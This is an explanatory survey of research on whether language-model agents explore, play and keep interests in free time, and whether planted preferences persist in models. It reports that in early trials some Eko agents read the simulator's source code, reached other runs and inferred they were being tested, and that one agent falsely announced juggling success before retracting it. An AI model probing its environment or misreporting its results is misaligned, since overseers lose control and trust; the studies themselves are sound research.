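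If so, the girl with the moths might like them a little more after deciding on a whim that they were her favourite insect. To form a lasting interest, she would still have to keep learning about them. Face ratings measure only liking, and a random number generator can supply an initial liking.

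## What language-model agents do with free time

Unlike a reinforcement learner, a language-model agent doesn't need a reward to keep acting. A language model has already learned from human writing what people tend to do next, so a researcher can start one, give it no task and watch. Researchers have reported very different results. Some agents invented sports and ran physics experiments for thirty hours, while others reread the same few files until they ran out of turns.

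### Thirty hours on an island

The busiest agents were the thirteen copies of Eko that Cloos and colleagues ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 Anthropic model. Their island has platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire, as well as twelve cubes, a ring, and a rock. The rock produces extra cubes when it hits something hard enough, which the instructions did not mention.

Eko's instructions gave it a curious character. The system prompt, which the model reads before anything else, begins "You are a being living in your world." SOUL.md describes Eko as curious and easily bored, and says that it loves exploring and learning new things and hates acting blindly. The file also allows strong opinions, jokes and swearing. Eko also received the opening message "Begin", a standing request not to stop, and a message five minutes before each hourly reset telling it to update its memory files.

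Eko's notebook may have had more influence than its persona. The file for general knowledge came with advice to separate what Eko had verified from what it only suspected, and to note the evidence for each hypothesis and what would confirm or refute it. This advice is a fair summary of experimental method, so it is not very surprising that the agents ran experiments.

Agent 9 got onto the Spire early by standing on the rock and some cubes. In its fourth hour it spelled out its name with 31 cubes, and in its fifth it accidentally threw the ring into the sea and built a heart in the ring's memory. Later it laid the ring on a ledge as a basketball hoop and set up ten cubes as bowling pins. From the fifteenth hour on, it made a different pattern on the ground every hour, ending with constellations. Eight of the thirteen agents reached the Spire, and four built towers at least ten cubes high.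 Some also rested. After finishing a model of a galaxy, agent 9 wrote that it was resting on the edge, then answered each of several requests to continue with a single full stop.

The episode that looks most like curiosity began in agent 1's sixth hour. The agent knew that a block thrown straight up from a standing position reached a height of 19.6 units. It expected a throw made during a jump to reach about 26, but the block went to 32. It guessed that a thrown block picks up some of the thrower's speed. If so, a throw made while falling should go lower than one made while standing, even though the thrower starts from higher up. The agent tried this, and the block rose only to 16.3. In the next hour it varied the delay between jumping and throwing, and the earliest throw went highest, to about 44.

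The guess was correct. In the program that runs the island, the velocity of a thrown object is

***v*** = *s* ***d*** + 6 ***u*** + 0.35 ***b***

where *s* is the speed of the throw (at most 10), ***d*** is its direction, ***u*** points straight up and ***b*** is the velocity of Eko's body. A full-strength upward throw from standing leaves at 10 + 6 = 16. If Eko is rising at 10, it leaves at 19.5, and since height depends on the square of speed, the block climbs almost half as far again above the point of release. Cloos and colleagues had not known that their simulator worked this way. Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had added the last term when it wrote the code for the world.

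This episode was chosen because it was a good one, but five other agents also reached the same explanation and tested it. The agents' reasoning was less reliable elsewhere. One agent compared measurements that were not comparable and decided that the ring flew further than other objects because its shape was aerodynamic, even though the island has no air resistance.

### Play, with and without the persona

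Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play, which they took from older writing on animals and people:

- The player follows unnecessary rules of its own. Agent 1 tried to hop all the way round a ring of eight cubes without touching the ground.
- It comes back to an activity and varies it.
- It makes believe. At four in the afternoon, agent 10 stood in a clock face made of cubes as the hour hand.
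- It pursues goals for their own sake and drops or changes them easily. Agent 1 took a last walk among 25 scattered blocks because it knew that the reset would remove them.

These criteria describe behaviour and don't show whether Eko enjoys anything. A language model read the records of every run and listed the episodes in which Eko did something on the island and showed at least one sign. It found 495 in the thirteen Claude runs, or about 38 per run. Five runs with GPT-5.5 averaged 15, and five with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 averaged 22. In a separate comparison of Claude models over ten hours, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on each sign.

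The instruction in SOUL.md to be curious was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for this activity. To test its effect, Cloos and colleagues ran five more Opus agents without the file. They also cut the system prompt down to the workspace's location, the fact that it persisted, and directions to the island's manual. They saw no clear difference in the range of things the agents did. The GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents had the whole persona and still did much less. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded making a pattern on the ground, and the GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time tidying files and resting.

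The test did not remove the notebook, with its advice about hypotheses, or the requests not to stop. Five agents are too few to reveal a modest difference, and counting activities from a fixed list would not show a change in how often or how eagerly an agent did them. Comparing companies is also harder because each model ran inside a different coding assistant with its own default instructions.

### What thirty hours taught them

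If the agents had only been acting busy, their free time should not have made them better at anything. To test this, Cloos and colleagues gave each experienced agent an hour on each of four tasks and compared it with a fresh copy with a blank notebook.

| Task | Thirteen experienced agents | Thirteen fresh copies |
|---|---|---|
| Build five-cube towers | 8 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 built more than two; the most was 6 |
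| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar | Similar |

Any advantage had to come from the notes. To find out which notes mattered, the researchers deleted every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's files and tested the agent again five times on each task. Without its notes on how to get cubes from the rock, agent 2 built two towers on average instead of six, and its other scores did not change. Without its notes on throwing in mid-jump, agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the Spire. It got more objects onto the Spire in the other task, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

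Some of the agents' notes were harmful. Agent 7 had written that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers deleted this note, its towers got taller. Agent 12 had recorded as verified that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never got onto a raised platform in thirty hours. An agent that records a wrong answer may stop investigating the question, and to an observer this looks the same as satisfied curiosity.

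One of the fresh copies shows how exploration can help with a task. The agent built two towers, worked out that twelve cubes could not make a third, and declared the goal met. Then it looked for things it had not tried, carried the rock down from a platform, and noticed a new cube. It threw the rock to see whether more would appear, and went on to build five towers.

### Whether the agents had interests

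Cloos and colleagues say on their project page that the agents specialised. Agent 12 is the clearest case, since it made a figure on the ground in every hour from the second to the thirtieth. It often began a session by looking through its list of earlier figures and choosing one that was missing. For example, it made a sailboat to go with an earlier anchor.

Agent 12 clearly showed two of the four marks of an interest. It returned to its figures after every reset, and it kept making them long after the novelty had gone. Growing depth is harder to see. Its programs became elaborate, and by the nineteenth hour one could steer around cubes already in place and recover from failed moves. But making a butterfly does not obviously require anything learned from making a heart, and someone who shuffled the pictures would probably struggle to put them back in order. We also don't know whether the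 agent preferred figures to other activities, because its false belief about jumping had ruled out much of what the others did. Agent 9, which could climb, also spent its last fifteen hours on ground patterns, so such patterns may be what Opus 4.7 tends to make on this island when it runs out of other ideas.

Agent 1's juggling is a better candidate. In its sixth hour it threw a block up and missed every catch. In the ninth it threw a block, walked away and got back in time to catch it, first on a round trip of eleven metres and then on one of twenty-three. By the nineteenth it could make five catches in a row, and in the twenty-second it juggled with the rock and the ring. In the twenty-eighth it carried both across the island so that it could have a block, the rock and the ring in the air at once. Most of these attempts depended on earlier ones, so an onlooker could put them roughly in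 order. But the agent did many other things in between, and nobody tested whether it would choose a new kind of throwing game over something equally unfamiliar.

Some of this persistence came from the experiment's design. When Cloos and colleagues let a session run for several hours, the agent grew less active and often fell into idle loops, so they restarted it every hour. After each restart, the agent read its notes and had a good chance of resuming a pastime it had recorded, much as each draw from the bag of coloured slips makes the same colour more likely next time. The first differences between the agents came from chance, and the notes preserved them. Nobody has tested whether agent 1 would take up something else if its notes on juggling were deleted and it had another thirty free hours.

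### Ten models in an office

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave agents a much duller environment. They built four folders of working documents, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing tables, and left unfinished business in each, including pending decisions and figures that did not agree. The agent could list, read and write files, run simple programs or finish. Nothing in the folder changed unless the agent changed it. The open-ended instructions were "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." and "You have no assigned task." Ten models did 1,800 runs of up to 50 turns under these instructions.

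| How the run ended | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Wrote no file and ran out of turns or time | 80.3% |
| Wrote no file, but read at least five and then chose to finish | 2.7% |
| Wrote only filler, such as "hello world" | 6.3% |
| Wrote something that agreed with the records | 9.3% |
| Wrote something that contradicted the records | 1.4% |

Kozachek and Srivastava call the open-ended runs idle, though the agent read the working documents in 96.9% of them. Only 18.7% of these runs led to a file or a task that the agent had set itself, compared with 86.0% when the instructions asked for a short summary of the folder.

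Much of the agents' reading was repetition, which makes it a weaker sign of curiosity. Across all the runs, including those with a task, agents used 27.3% of their turns to reread files and only 7.9% to read a working document for the first time. Each folder held about a dozen files, so an agent that wanted to know their contents could have read them all well within its 50 turns. Mistral-Small opened the introductory file on its first turn and was still rereading it on its fiftieth.

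The averages hide large differences between models. Gemma-3-12B never produced anything. Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of its runs, but more than half of its runs yielded only filler. Llama-3.1-8B spent 36 turns of one run listing folders and, in between, created four empty ones. Claude Sonnet 4, which produced something in 32% of runs, typically read each file once, wrote one summary and stopped.

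Some of the inactivity may have come from reluctance to change someone else's work without being asked, just as a new employee would probably ask before changing the hospital's staffing tables. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent noted that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask for one, so the researchers recorded these runs as inaction. In an almost empty folder, with nobody's work to disturb, only 1.2% of runs included such a remark. This reluctance explains at most part of the result, because in about half of the runs the agent wrote nothing and mentioned neither needing an instruction nor wanting to leave the files alone.

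### Agents with only themselves for company

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested six leading models of the time, three times each, in hardly any surroundings. Each agent could store and search its own notes and send messages to a human operator, who answered briefly. After each reply, the program started the agent again, for ten cycles in all. The system prompt called the agent "task-free" and "designed for continuous exploration", and told it that it could do what it wanted and must choose for itself what to explore.

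None of the agents was idle, and Szeider sorted the eighteen runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent set itself a project. One run of OpenAI's o3 began by recalling what it knew about how ants find food. It then proposed a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes, worked out the mathematics, wrote a program it could not run, and found four errors by tracing through the code. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. Google's Gemini predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its notes first. It concluded that it could not foresee its exact actions and decided to predict only the kind of action. In the remaining seven, the agent philosophised about its own nature. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, moved from the puzzle of a ship whose planks are all replaced to theories of consciousness.

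The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 were projects, all three runs of Opus were philosophy, and xAI's Grok 4 did something different each time. If each run were equally likely to follow any of the three patterns, a model's three runs would match one time in nine, and three or more of the six models would have matching runs only about 2% of the time. Szeider kept the randomness in the models' choice of words low, which makes repeated runs more alike and may explain some of the agreement. But Grok's runs differed even though its setting was as low as any.

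Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes conversations between two copies of the model that had no task and very open instructions. The copies almost always turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence, and in many conversations they went on to express gratitude and discuss spiritual themes. Two copies of one model have nothing to investigate except the information they already share, and each tends to pick up and amplify whatever the other begins. This shared drift is a tendency of the model, like Opus's philosophy in Szeider's runs, so we would not expect it to give two copies different interests.

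### Small models and task training

A smaller model needed much more help. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The program prompted the agent to propose a task at the start of each run and let it save notes for later runs at the end. The agent solved its own tasks well but chose them poorly. It looked through the files around it only if the system prompt encouraged it to explore, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones. If it failed to record that it had finished a task, it would propose that task again.

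Left to itself for many runs, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter and several programs that recognise square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these are all common exercises in language models' training data. When a person asked for something more novel, the agent complied on the next run but then lost the request because it had not written it down.

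Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness in *Look Before You Leap*. They listed the places, objects and possible actions in three kinds of simulated text world, gave each agent up to 100 steps, and counted the share of the list that it found. The agents had no specific task, but their instructions told them to explore and collect as much useful information as they could, so this was closer to an assignment than to free time. Even so, Qwen3-4B found only 28.5% of the list, while GPT-4.1 found 49.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5%.

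After reinforcement learning that rewarded only completing tasks, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell to 18.8%. The same training lowered the coverage of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 22.2% to 12.6%. In a world built around science experiments, Qwen2.5-7B had explored for 63 steps on average before the training, but afterward it stopped after about seven. We would expect this from the argument about the value of information, because a reward for finishing a familiar task gives a system no credit for exploring, and exploring may even slow it down.

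This loss can be avoided. When Ye and colleagues mixed in some training that rewarded coverage, the models explored more efficiently and also did better at tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 must also have had plenty of training on tasks, yet it explored very thoroughly. The loss therefore shows what narrow training does to small models in these worlds, and we cannot assume that training in general has the same effect.

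### Why the results differ so much

| Study | Models | Surroundings | Time and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloos and colleagues | Mainly Claude Opus 4.7 | An island with working physics | 30 hours, with notes and hourly restarts |
| Kozachek and Srivastava | Ten, mostly small or older | A fixed folder of documents | Up to 50 turns |
| Szeider | Six leading models of 2025 | Notes and an operator | Ten cycles, with notes |
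| Nachkov and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | The agent's own program files | Several runs, with notes |
| Ye and colleagues | Small models and two larger ones | Three text worlds | Up to 100 steps |

The choice of model mattered in every study that compared several models. Opus 4.7 did more than GPT-5.5 on the same island, and Opus 4.5 found three times as much as Qwen3-4B in the same text worlds. Kozachek and Srivastava had a limited budget and used mostly small or older models, so their figure of 80.3% is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

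The model alone cannot explain the difference, because Claude Sonnet 4 took part in two of the studies. It was active for all ten cycles of all three runs in Szeider's study, but produced something in fewer than a third of its runs in the office folders. The two studies measured activity differently, and philosophical notes would not have counted as work in the office. But the office agent could also finish when it liked, whereas Szeider's program always started it again. Sonnet finished on its ninth turn in one office run with the instruction "Do what you want."

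Eko could not choose to stop either. Cloos and colleagues report that the model often signalled that it was done and ended its turn, and each time it received a message asking it to continue. Without that message, it might have left very little free-time activity to record.

The effect of wording depends on the model and on what the words change. The small Qwen agent explored only when told to, while Opus explored with or without a persona. In the office, Kozachek and Srivastava also tried "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." This made almost no difference for the nine models they could compare directly: 19% of runs produced something, compared with 17% before. Naming an actual task made a very large difference. Most of their models seem to have treated any vague instruction as no instruction at all. They warn that the figures for individual models shift with the wording,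 so a ranking based on one prompt may not hold for another.

Finally, the surroundings have to offer something to find out. On the island, every throw produces a result that the agent could not have read anywhere. Once an agent has read a folder of documents, it has nothing more to learn there unless it thinks of comparing one file with another. The models produced something in 18.7% of runs with real documents and 16.0% of runs in the nearly empty folder, a difference that could be chance. But with documents to look at, they tested the limits of what the system would let them do 60% less often.

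### How curious the agents looked

Eko's experiment on throwing is good evidence for two of the marks of curiosity. It addressed a gap in the agent's own knowledge, because a result of 32 units could surprise only an agent that had already measured a standing throw. It also led to new questions. After the next reset, the agent asked whether the extra height would simply add to that of a raised platform, predicted a peak of about 54, and measured 62.

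In early trials, before Cloos and colleagues sealed Eko off from the rest of the computer, some agents looked for answers in ways nobody intended. They read the island's source code, found other runs and began interacting with them. Some worked out from the names of nearby folders that they were in an experiment, and started taking notes on what it might be testing. Most people would call a child curious for looking behind the stage to see how the puppets work, but the agents may also have been following a coding assistant's trained habit of reading whatever code it finds.

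The other marks of curiosity have less support. Claude Sonnet 4 stopped when it had read every file, but it may only have thought that a summary completed the job. Other models kept rereading unchanged files when there was nothing more to learn from them. The island had no equivalent of the random screen, so we do not know how long Eko would have watched one. No one tested whether these agents would give up something else they wanted in exchange for an answer. The stated purpose of Eko's notebook is to guide future behaviour, so any fact about the island might be useful, and an agent following that advice could be collecting facts for that reason.

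### Copying curious people

Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for his agents' reflections on themselves. The same doubt applies to all these studies, because people have written a great deal about castaways who explore islands, scientists who notice an odd measurement, and philosophers who wonder what they are. A model might produce similar text by continuing the patterns it was trained on, without any curiosity.

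There is strong evidence that the agents copied their content. Basketball, bowling, constellations and a Christmas tree made of cubes come from human culture, just as the small Qwen agent's calculators came from programming exercises. Eko's excitement is also weak evidence of curiosity, because SOUL.md encouraged it to swear when something was brilliant. Self-reports are generally unreliable. When Szeider had each of his six models take over every agent's records and rate its level of conscious experience from 1 to 10, the same record could score anywhere from 1 to 9.

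An agent's account of what it has done can also be wrong. Agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two blocks, wrongly announced ten perfect cycles, and built a monument to them. When it then tried for fifty cycles, the program reported complete success in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent saw that this was impossible, worked out that it had been grabbing each block again just after letting go, and withdrew the record. It then did ten proper cycles, which took 30.7 seconds.

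That episode also shows the limits of the objection. Agent 10 changed its mind because of how long its blocks stayed in the air, which it could not have learned from training text because the island did not exist when the model was trained. Cloos and colleagues similarly argue that memorised examples cannot explain everything Eko did, since the agents learned things that made them better at later tasks. They are right about that, but a model could have learned the general manner of a curious person and applied it to new material. This weaker kind of copying is compatible with every result from the island.

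Whether it matters depends on what curiosity is. If curiosity has to be felt, these records can't settle the question. If only its causes and effects count, as functionalists hold, then an agent that copied the manner thoroughly enough would be curious, wherever the manner came from. It would still be unclear whether Eko's behaviour depends on what it knows or only on what a curious character would be expected to say next. Cloos and colleagues have released the engine that runs the island, so an experimenter could test this by rebuilding the world, letting an agent master throwing, and then changing 0.35 to zero without telling it. If the agent noticed its throws falling short and went back to measuring them, that would be strong evidence that its behaviour depends on what it knows, whereas if it went on announcing discoveries, it would more likely be playing a character.

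## Whether a preference planted in a language model lasts

The agents in the free-time studies mostly followed the tastes their training had given them. To find out whether a language model would keep up an arbitrary interest, a researcher has to give it one. Models tend to pick the same things when asked to choose at random, so simply asking the model to pick a subject may not give it an arbitrary interest.

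### Why the model should not draw its own subject

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each of 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored pairs of answers for similarity, up to a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a single request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models most often compared it to a river.

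Some of this similarity comes from answering the same question. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same request had similarity scores above 0.8 even when they expressed different ideas. They also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, but many rarer comparisons also appeared, such as a glacier or a candle.

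Models can produce some variety, and Schaeffer and colleagues got more of it by changing the prompt. But a fair draw requires more than variety, because every subject must have a known chance of being picked. If 80.5% of answers include a river, two answers picked at random will both include one about 65% of the time, while two fair draws from a list of a thousand subjects will match 0.1% of the time.

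Asking the model for a random number instead would probably not help. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of numbers below 1,000, and each model picked the larger number between 70% and 79% of the time. When choosing between two baby names, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the one listed first 82% of the time. A list of options written by a model is also suspect. When Gemini listed imaginary cities, it produced runs of names with a shared theme, such as the seasons, and the models favoured some themes over others under many ways of asking. The draw therefore needs an ordinary random number generator and a list from another source, such as a library's subject catalogue.

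Models left to themselves also show little individuality. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) told 20 models that they had free time and could write about anything. Another model labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative", and the most common subjects were memory and attention. The models differed more when they had web search and a command line, though copies of the same model shared the same tastes. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

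### Written instructions

The simplest way to plant a preference is to write an instruction, such as "You love knots". The preference then depends only on that line and whatever the agent writes because of it.

Microsoft's *Vibe Gaming* describes game characters that act on their own and save memories and skills. A player first writes each character a "soul", which can include a personality and a long-term dream. Microsoft says that even characters with similar souls can develop in different directions, but it supports this with demonstrations rather than measurements, so we can't tell how much of a character's later behaviour comes from its soul.

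*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on how easily a persona set by written instructions breaks. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues gave three small models eleven personas, such as sarcastic, poetic or mathematical, then added a line to each request telling the model to drop any role and answer as its real self. A separate program tried to identify the persona from the answer. When the persona came only from written instructions, the models frequently went back to sounding like an ordinary helpful assistant.

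This weakness might matter less in free time, when nobody tells the agent to drop the role. But thirty hours of other text could have a similar effect to one contrary instruction, and the experiment was too short to show whether it would.

### Further training

Maiya and colleagues also trained the personas into the models. They began with about ten first-person statements describing a character. A larger model answered requests in that character, and they trained the small model to favor those answers over its own. The small model then wrote 10,000 descriptions of itself and held 2,000 conversations with itself, all in character, and they trained it on the results.

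The trained personas held up better than personas written in a prompt when the models were told to drop the role. They also affected which traits the models chose. Maiya and colleagues told each model to pick one of two traits and adopt it without naming it, then had another model guess the trait from the answer. From 25,000 answers, they ranked about 150 traits by how often a model chose them. Before training, the three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. After all three were trained on the same "loving" persona, the average was 0.87.

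This is good evidence that training can plant a stable preference in a model and override some of its existing ones. However, the planted preference is for a manner of speaking. Even the mathematical persona, which the researchers describe as obsessed with logic, is a way of talking about any subject a user brings up. Nobody tested whether a model with that persona would study mathematics if left alone, or make progress in it.

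Training data can also plant a preference without mentioning it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) investigates an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A researcher tells one model that it loves cats, then has it continue lists of three-digit numbers. The researcher discards any output that contains anything else and trains a second model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model sometimes answers "cat". Nief and colleagues got the same effect with owls, eagles and wolves.

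A planted preference is fragile and depends on both the training method and the opening instructions. It relies on LoRA, a common training method that leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new ones. The preference is weak or absent if the added set is too small or too large, and it disappears if training changes all the original weights instead. One Qwen model, trained under opening instructions that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under those same instructions but in only 0.9% under Qwen's standard ones. These figures measure only how often a word turns up in answers about favourites, and the model had no opportunity to find out anything about wolves.

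OpenAI accidentally planted a fixation on goblins in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses after the launch of GPT-5.1. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". By those figures, a Nerdy response used the word about 78 times as often, on average, as any other response. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward used to train this personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

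The habit then spread to answers given without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI suggests that answers mentioning goblins entered the data for later training, which made further mentions more likely. It withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins so often that the company added an instruction to suppress them.

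The goblin fixation resembles a lasting seeded preference in that nobody chose goblins and the fixation outlasted the feature that produced it. But it was a habit of mentioning goblins, and OpenAI doesn't report that any model sought out facts about them or knew more about them by the end. Every copy of the model also had the same habit, whereas agents given different random preferences would each need separate training. LoRA makes that feasible, because each agent could have its own small set of added weights.

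### Changed activations

Developers can also change a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of its model called Golden Gate Claude. Its researchers had found a pattern of activations that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge and held that pattern at a high level, so the model brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

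Maiya and colleagues compared this kind of steering with their other two methods. In two of their three models, a steered persona lasted much better than a written one when the model was told to drop the role, but it did poorly in the third. Steered answers were sometimes so exaggerated that they made no sense. When another model judged which answers were more coherent, it picked the trained persona's over the steered persona's 78% to 94% of the time.

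A steered model returns to its subject very reliably, but it does so even when the subject is irrelevant, and steering adds nothing to what it knows. This behavior is closer to an obsession than to an interest, and it lasts only while the researchers keep steering the model.

### Whether a preference governs what a model does

To support an interest, a preference must also affect what a model does when it has other options. Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that a model's choices between pairs of outcomes can form a consistent ranking, and that more capable models have more consistent rankings. But the study only recorded stated preferences, and the models' choices had no consequences for them.

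In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked three Claude models 300 times each what they would like to talk about. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 often named consciousness or understanding. To have the models act on their answers, Tagliabue and Dung then built four rooms, each containing twenty letters to read and reply to. One room had letters on the model's preferred subjects, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

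Each model had ten sessions without coins. In ten more, it received 200 coins and had to pay 20 to enter the preferred room or 2 to enter the criticism room. In the last ten, it earned 2 coins for entering the preferred room and 20 for entering the criticism room. The table shows the share of letters that came from the preferred room, calculated from the reported averages. A model with no preference would score about 25%.

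| Model | No coins | Preferred room costs the most | Preferred room pays the least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 43% | 36% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 56% | 28% | 25% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Opus 4 kept some of its preference throughout. Sonnet 4 had the strongest preference without coins, but it almost disappeared when there were coins. Sonnet 3.7 hardly had any preference to begin with.

The fees were a weak test because the agent could easily afford them. One fee let it stay in a room and read everything there, so it could have entered all four rooms for 42 of its 200 coins, which had no other use. Sonnet 4 didn't work out that it could stay after paying, so its lower score may reflect confusion rather than a weak preference. The payments to agents were flawed because an agent could earn them without reading. Sonnet 3.7 kept going in and out of the criticism room and collected an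 average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. The critical letters also questioned what the models really were, which is close to the subject that two of them preferred.

At most, then, Opus 4 showed a stable choice. The experimenters hadn't planted that choice, so the experiment doesn't show whether a planted preference would be as stable.

Wang and colleagues made the consequences of a choice more direct by having models start work on whatever they chose. Some questions were designed to elicit the kind of thing models write in free time, and nearly every model preferred these to every kind of question people had asked. Models also chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. A planted preference would have to compete with these tastes, so a randomly drawn preference for alphabetical order might fail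 where one for cellular automata would succeed.

A consistent ranking may still have little influence on effort. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) worked out how seven models ranked outcomes such as lives saved in different countries. The rankings predicted 94% of choices that weren't used to build them. The researchers then had each model write essays and other texts for an imaginary competition where winning would bring about an outcome it ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which could easily be chance. When the researchers simply urged the model to do well, judges preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time.

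The stakes in that competition were remote because a model had to suppose that a sponsor would act on its essay. An interest might affect behavior more, since it concerns what the agent itself does next. But a model that reliably says it prefers knots may still put no extra work into them.

The wording of a question can also matter more than the preference. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models chose one option in 4.3% of responses to one version of a question and in 68.8% of responses to a logically equivalent version. Buchanan and Foster found in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) that models' economic choices also depend on how the options are presented. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that models often misstate the trade-offs their own decisions imply, so asking a model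 to explain itself is not a reliable check. A better test would be to offer the planted subject in many different ways and count how often the model chooses it.

### What saved notes add

A planted preference can bring an agent back to a subject, but it doesn't store what the agent learned there. An agent given only the line "You love knots" would start every session knowing no more about knots than it did in the first. Any knowledge it builds up across sessions has to come from its saved files.

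When Cloos and colleagues deleted one piece of knowledge from an Eko agent's notes, the agent lost the skill that went with it. They didn't test whether deleting the record of a pastime would make the agent drop it. Tagliabue and Dung saw a related effect by accident. Their program showed the agent only its last 100 actions, so the number of letters in each room eventually dropped out of view. Sonnet 4 then often stopped reading before it had finished the letters, and the researchers suspect the missing information was the reason. Losing a record may therefore end an activity even if the preference behind it remains.

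An agent's notes might also keep it on a subject even if someone removed the line that planted the preference. After fifteen hours on knots, for example, its files could be full of half-finished diagrams and open questions that lead it to continue.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave an agent a randomly drawn subject and a long period of free time, then checked whether its knowledge of that subject deepened. Szeider's agents had free time and a lasting memory, but no drawn subject. Eko had thirty hours and a curious disposition, but its makers chose that disposition. The following design, meant only as an illustration, would include the random subject, the free time and the check.

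A random number generator picks a subject for each agent from a library catalogue. The agents all run on the same model for thirty hours, and their instructions differ in one line. They have notes and a searchable library that covers every subject in the catalogue.

| Group | Line in the instructions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | "You love knots." | Plants the preference |
| Mention | "The last user of this workspace loved knots." | Shows the effect of merely reading the word |
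| Assignment | "Study knots." | Shows how the agent treats a task |
| Control | None | Shows the model's own tastes |

The mention group matters because of the goblins. If its agents write about knots as often as those in the preference group, the word alone was enough to prompt the writing. The assignment group would show whether "You love knots" has any effect beyond that of an order.

During the run, the researchers could test for signs of interest much as in the twenty rooms, by closing the knot section of the library for a few hours or offering the agent another equally unfamiliar subject. To see whether the agent would give up other reading for knots, they could limit it to a hundred pages an hour and count each page on knots as two. To test for depth, they could set an exam at five, fifteen and thirty hours, and ask a judge which of two sessions came first.

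Halfway through, they would divide the preference group into four.

| | Notes kept | Notes deleted |
|---|---|---|
| **Line kept** | The agent should carry on from where it was | The agent should return to knots as a beginner |
| **Line removed** | The agent should carry on only if its notes sustain the interest | The agent should stop, unless the model favours knots anyway |

Suppose each quarter has thirty agents. A judge who doesn't know the draws reads each agent's last five hours and picks its subject from a list of ten. By guessing, the judge would get about three of the thirty right, and would get nine or more right only about one time in 500. If the judge got nine or more right among the agents that had kept their notes but lost the line, that would be good evidence that a random preference had started behavior that no longer depended on that preference. The researchers could repeat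 the experiment with a preference trained in by LoRA, and detach the added weights halfway through instead of removing the line.

The library could also include a few subjects in which every page repeats the same ten facts in different words. An agent whose interest depends on learning should soon move on to other subjects, while one that is only acting enthusiastic might keep reading.
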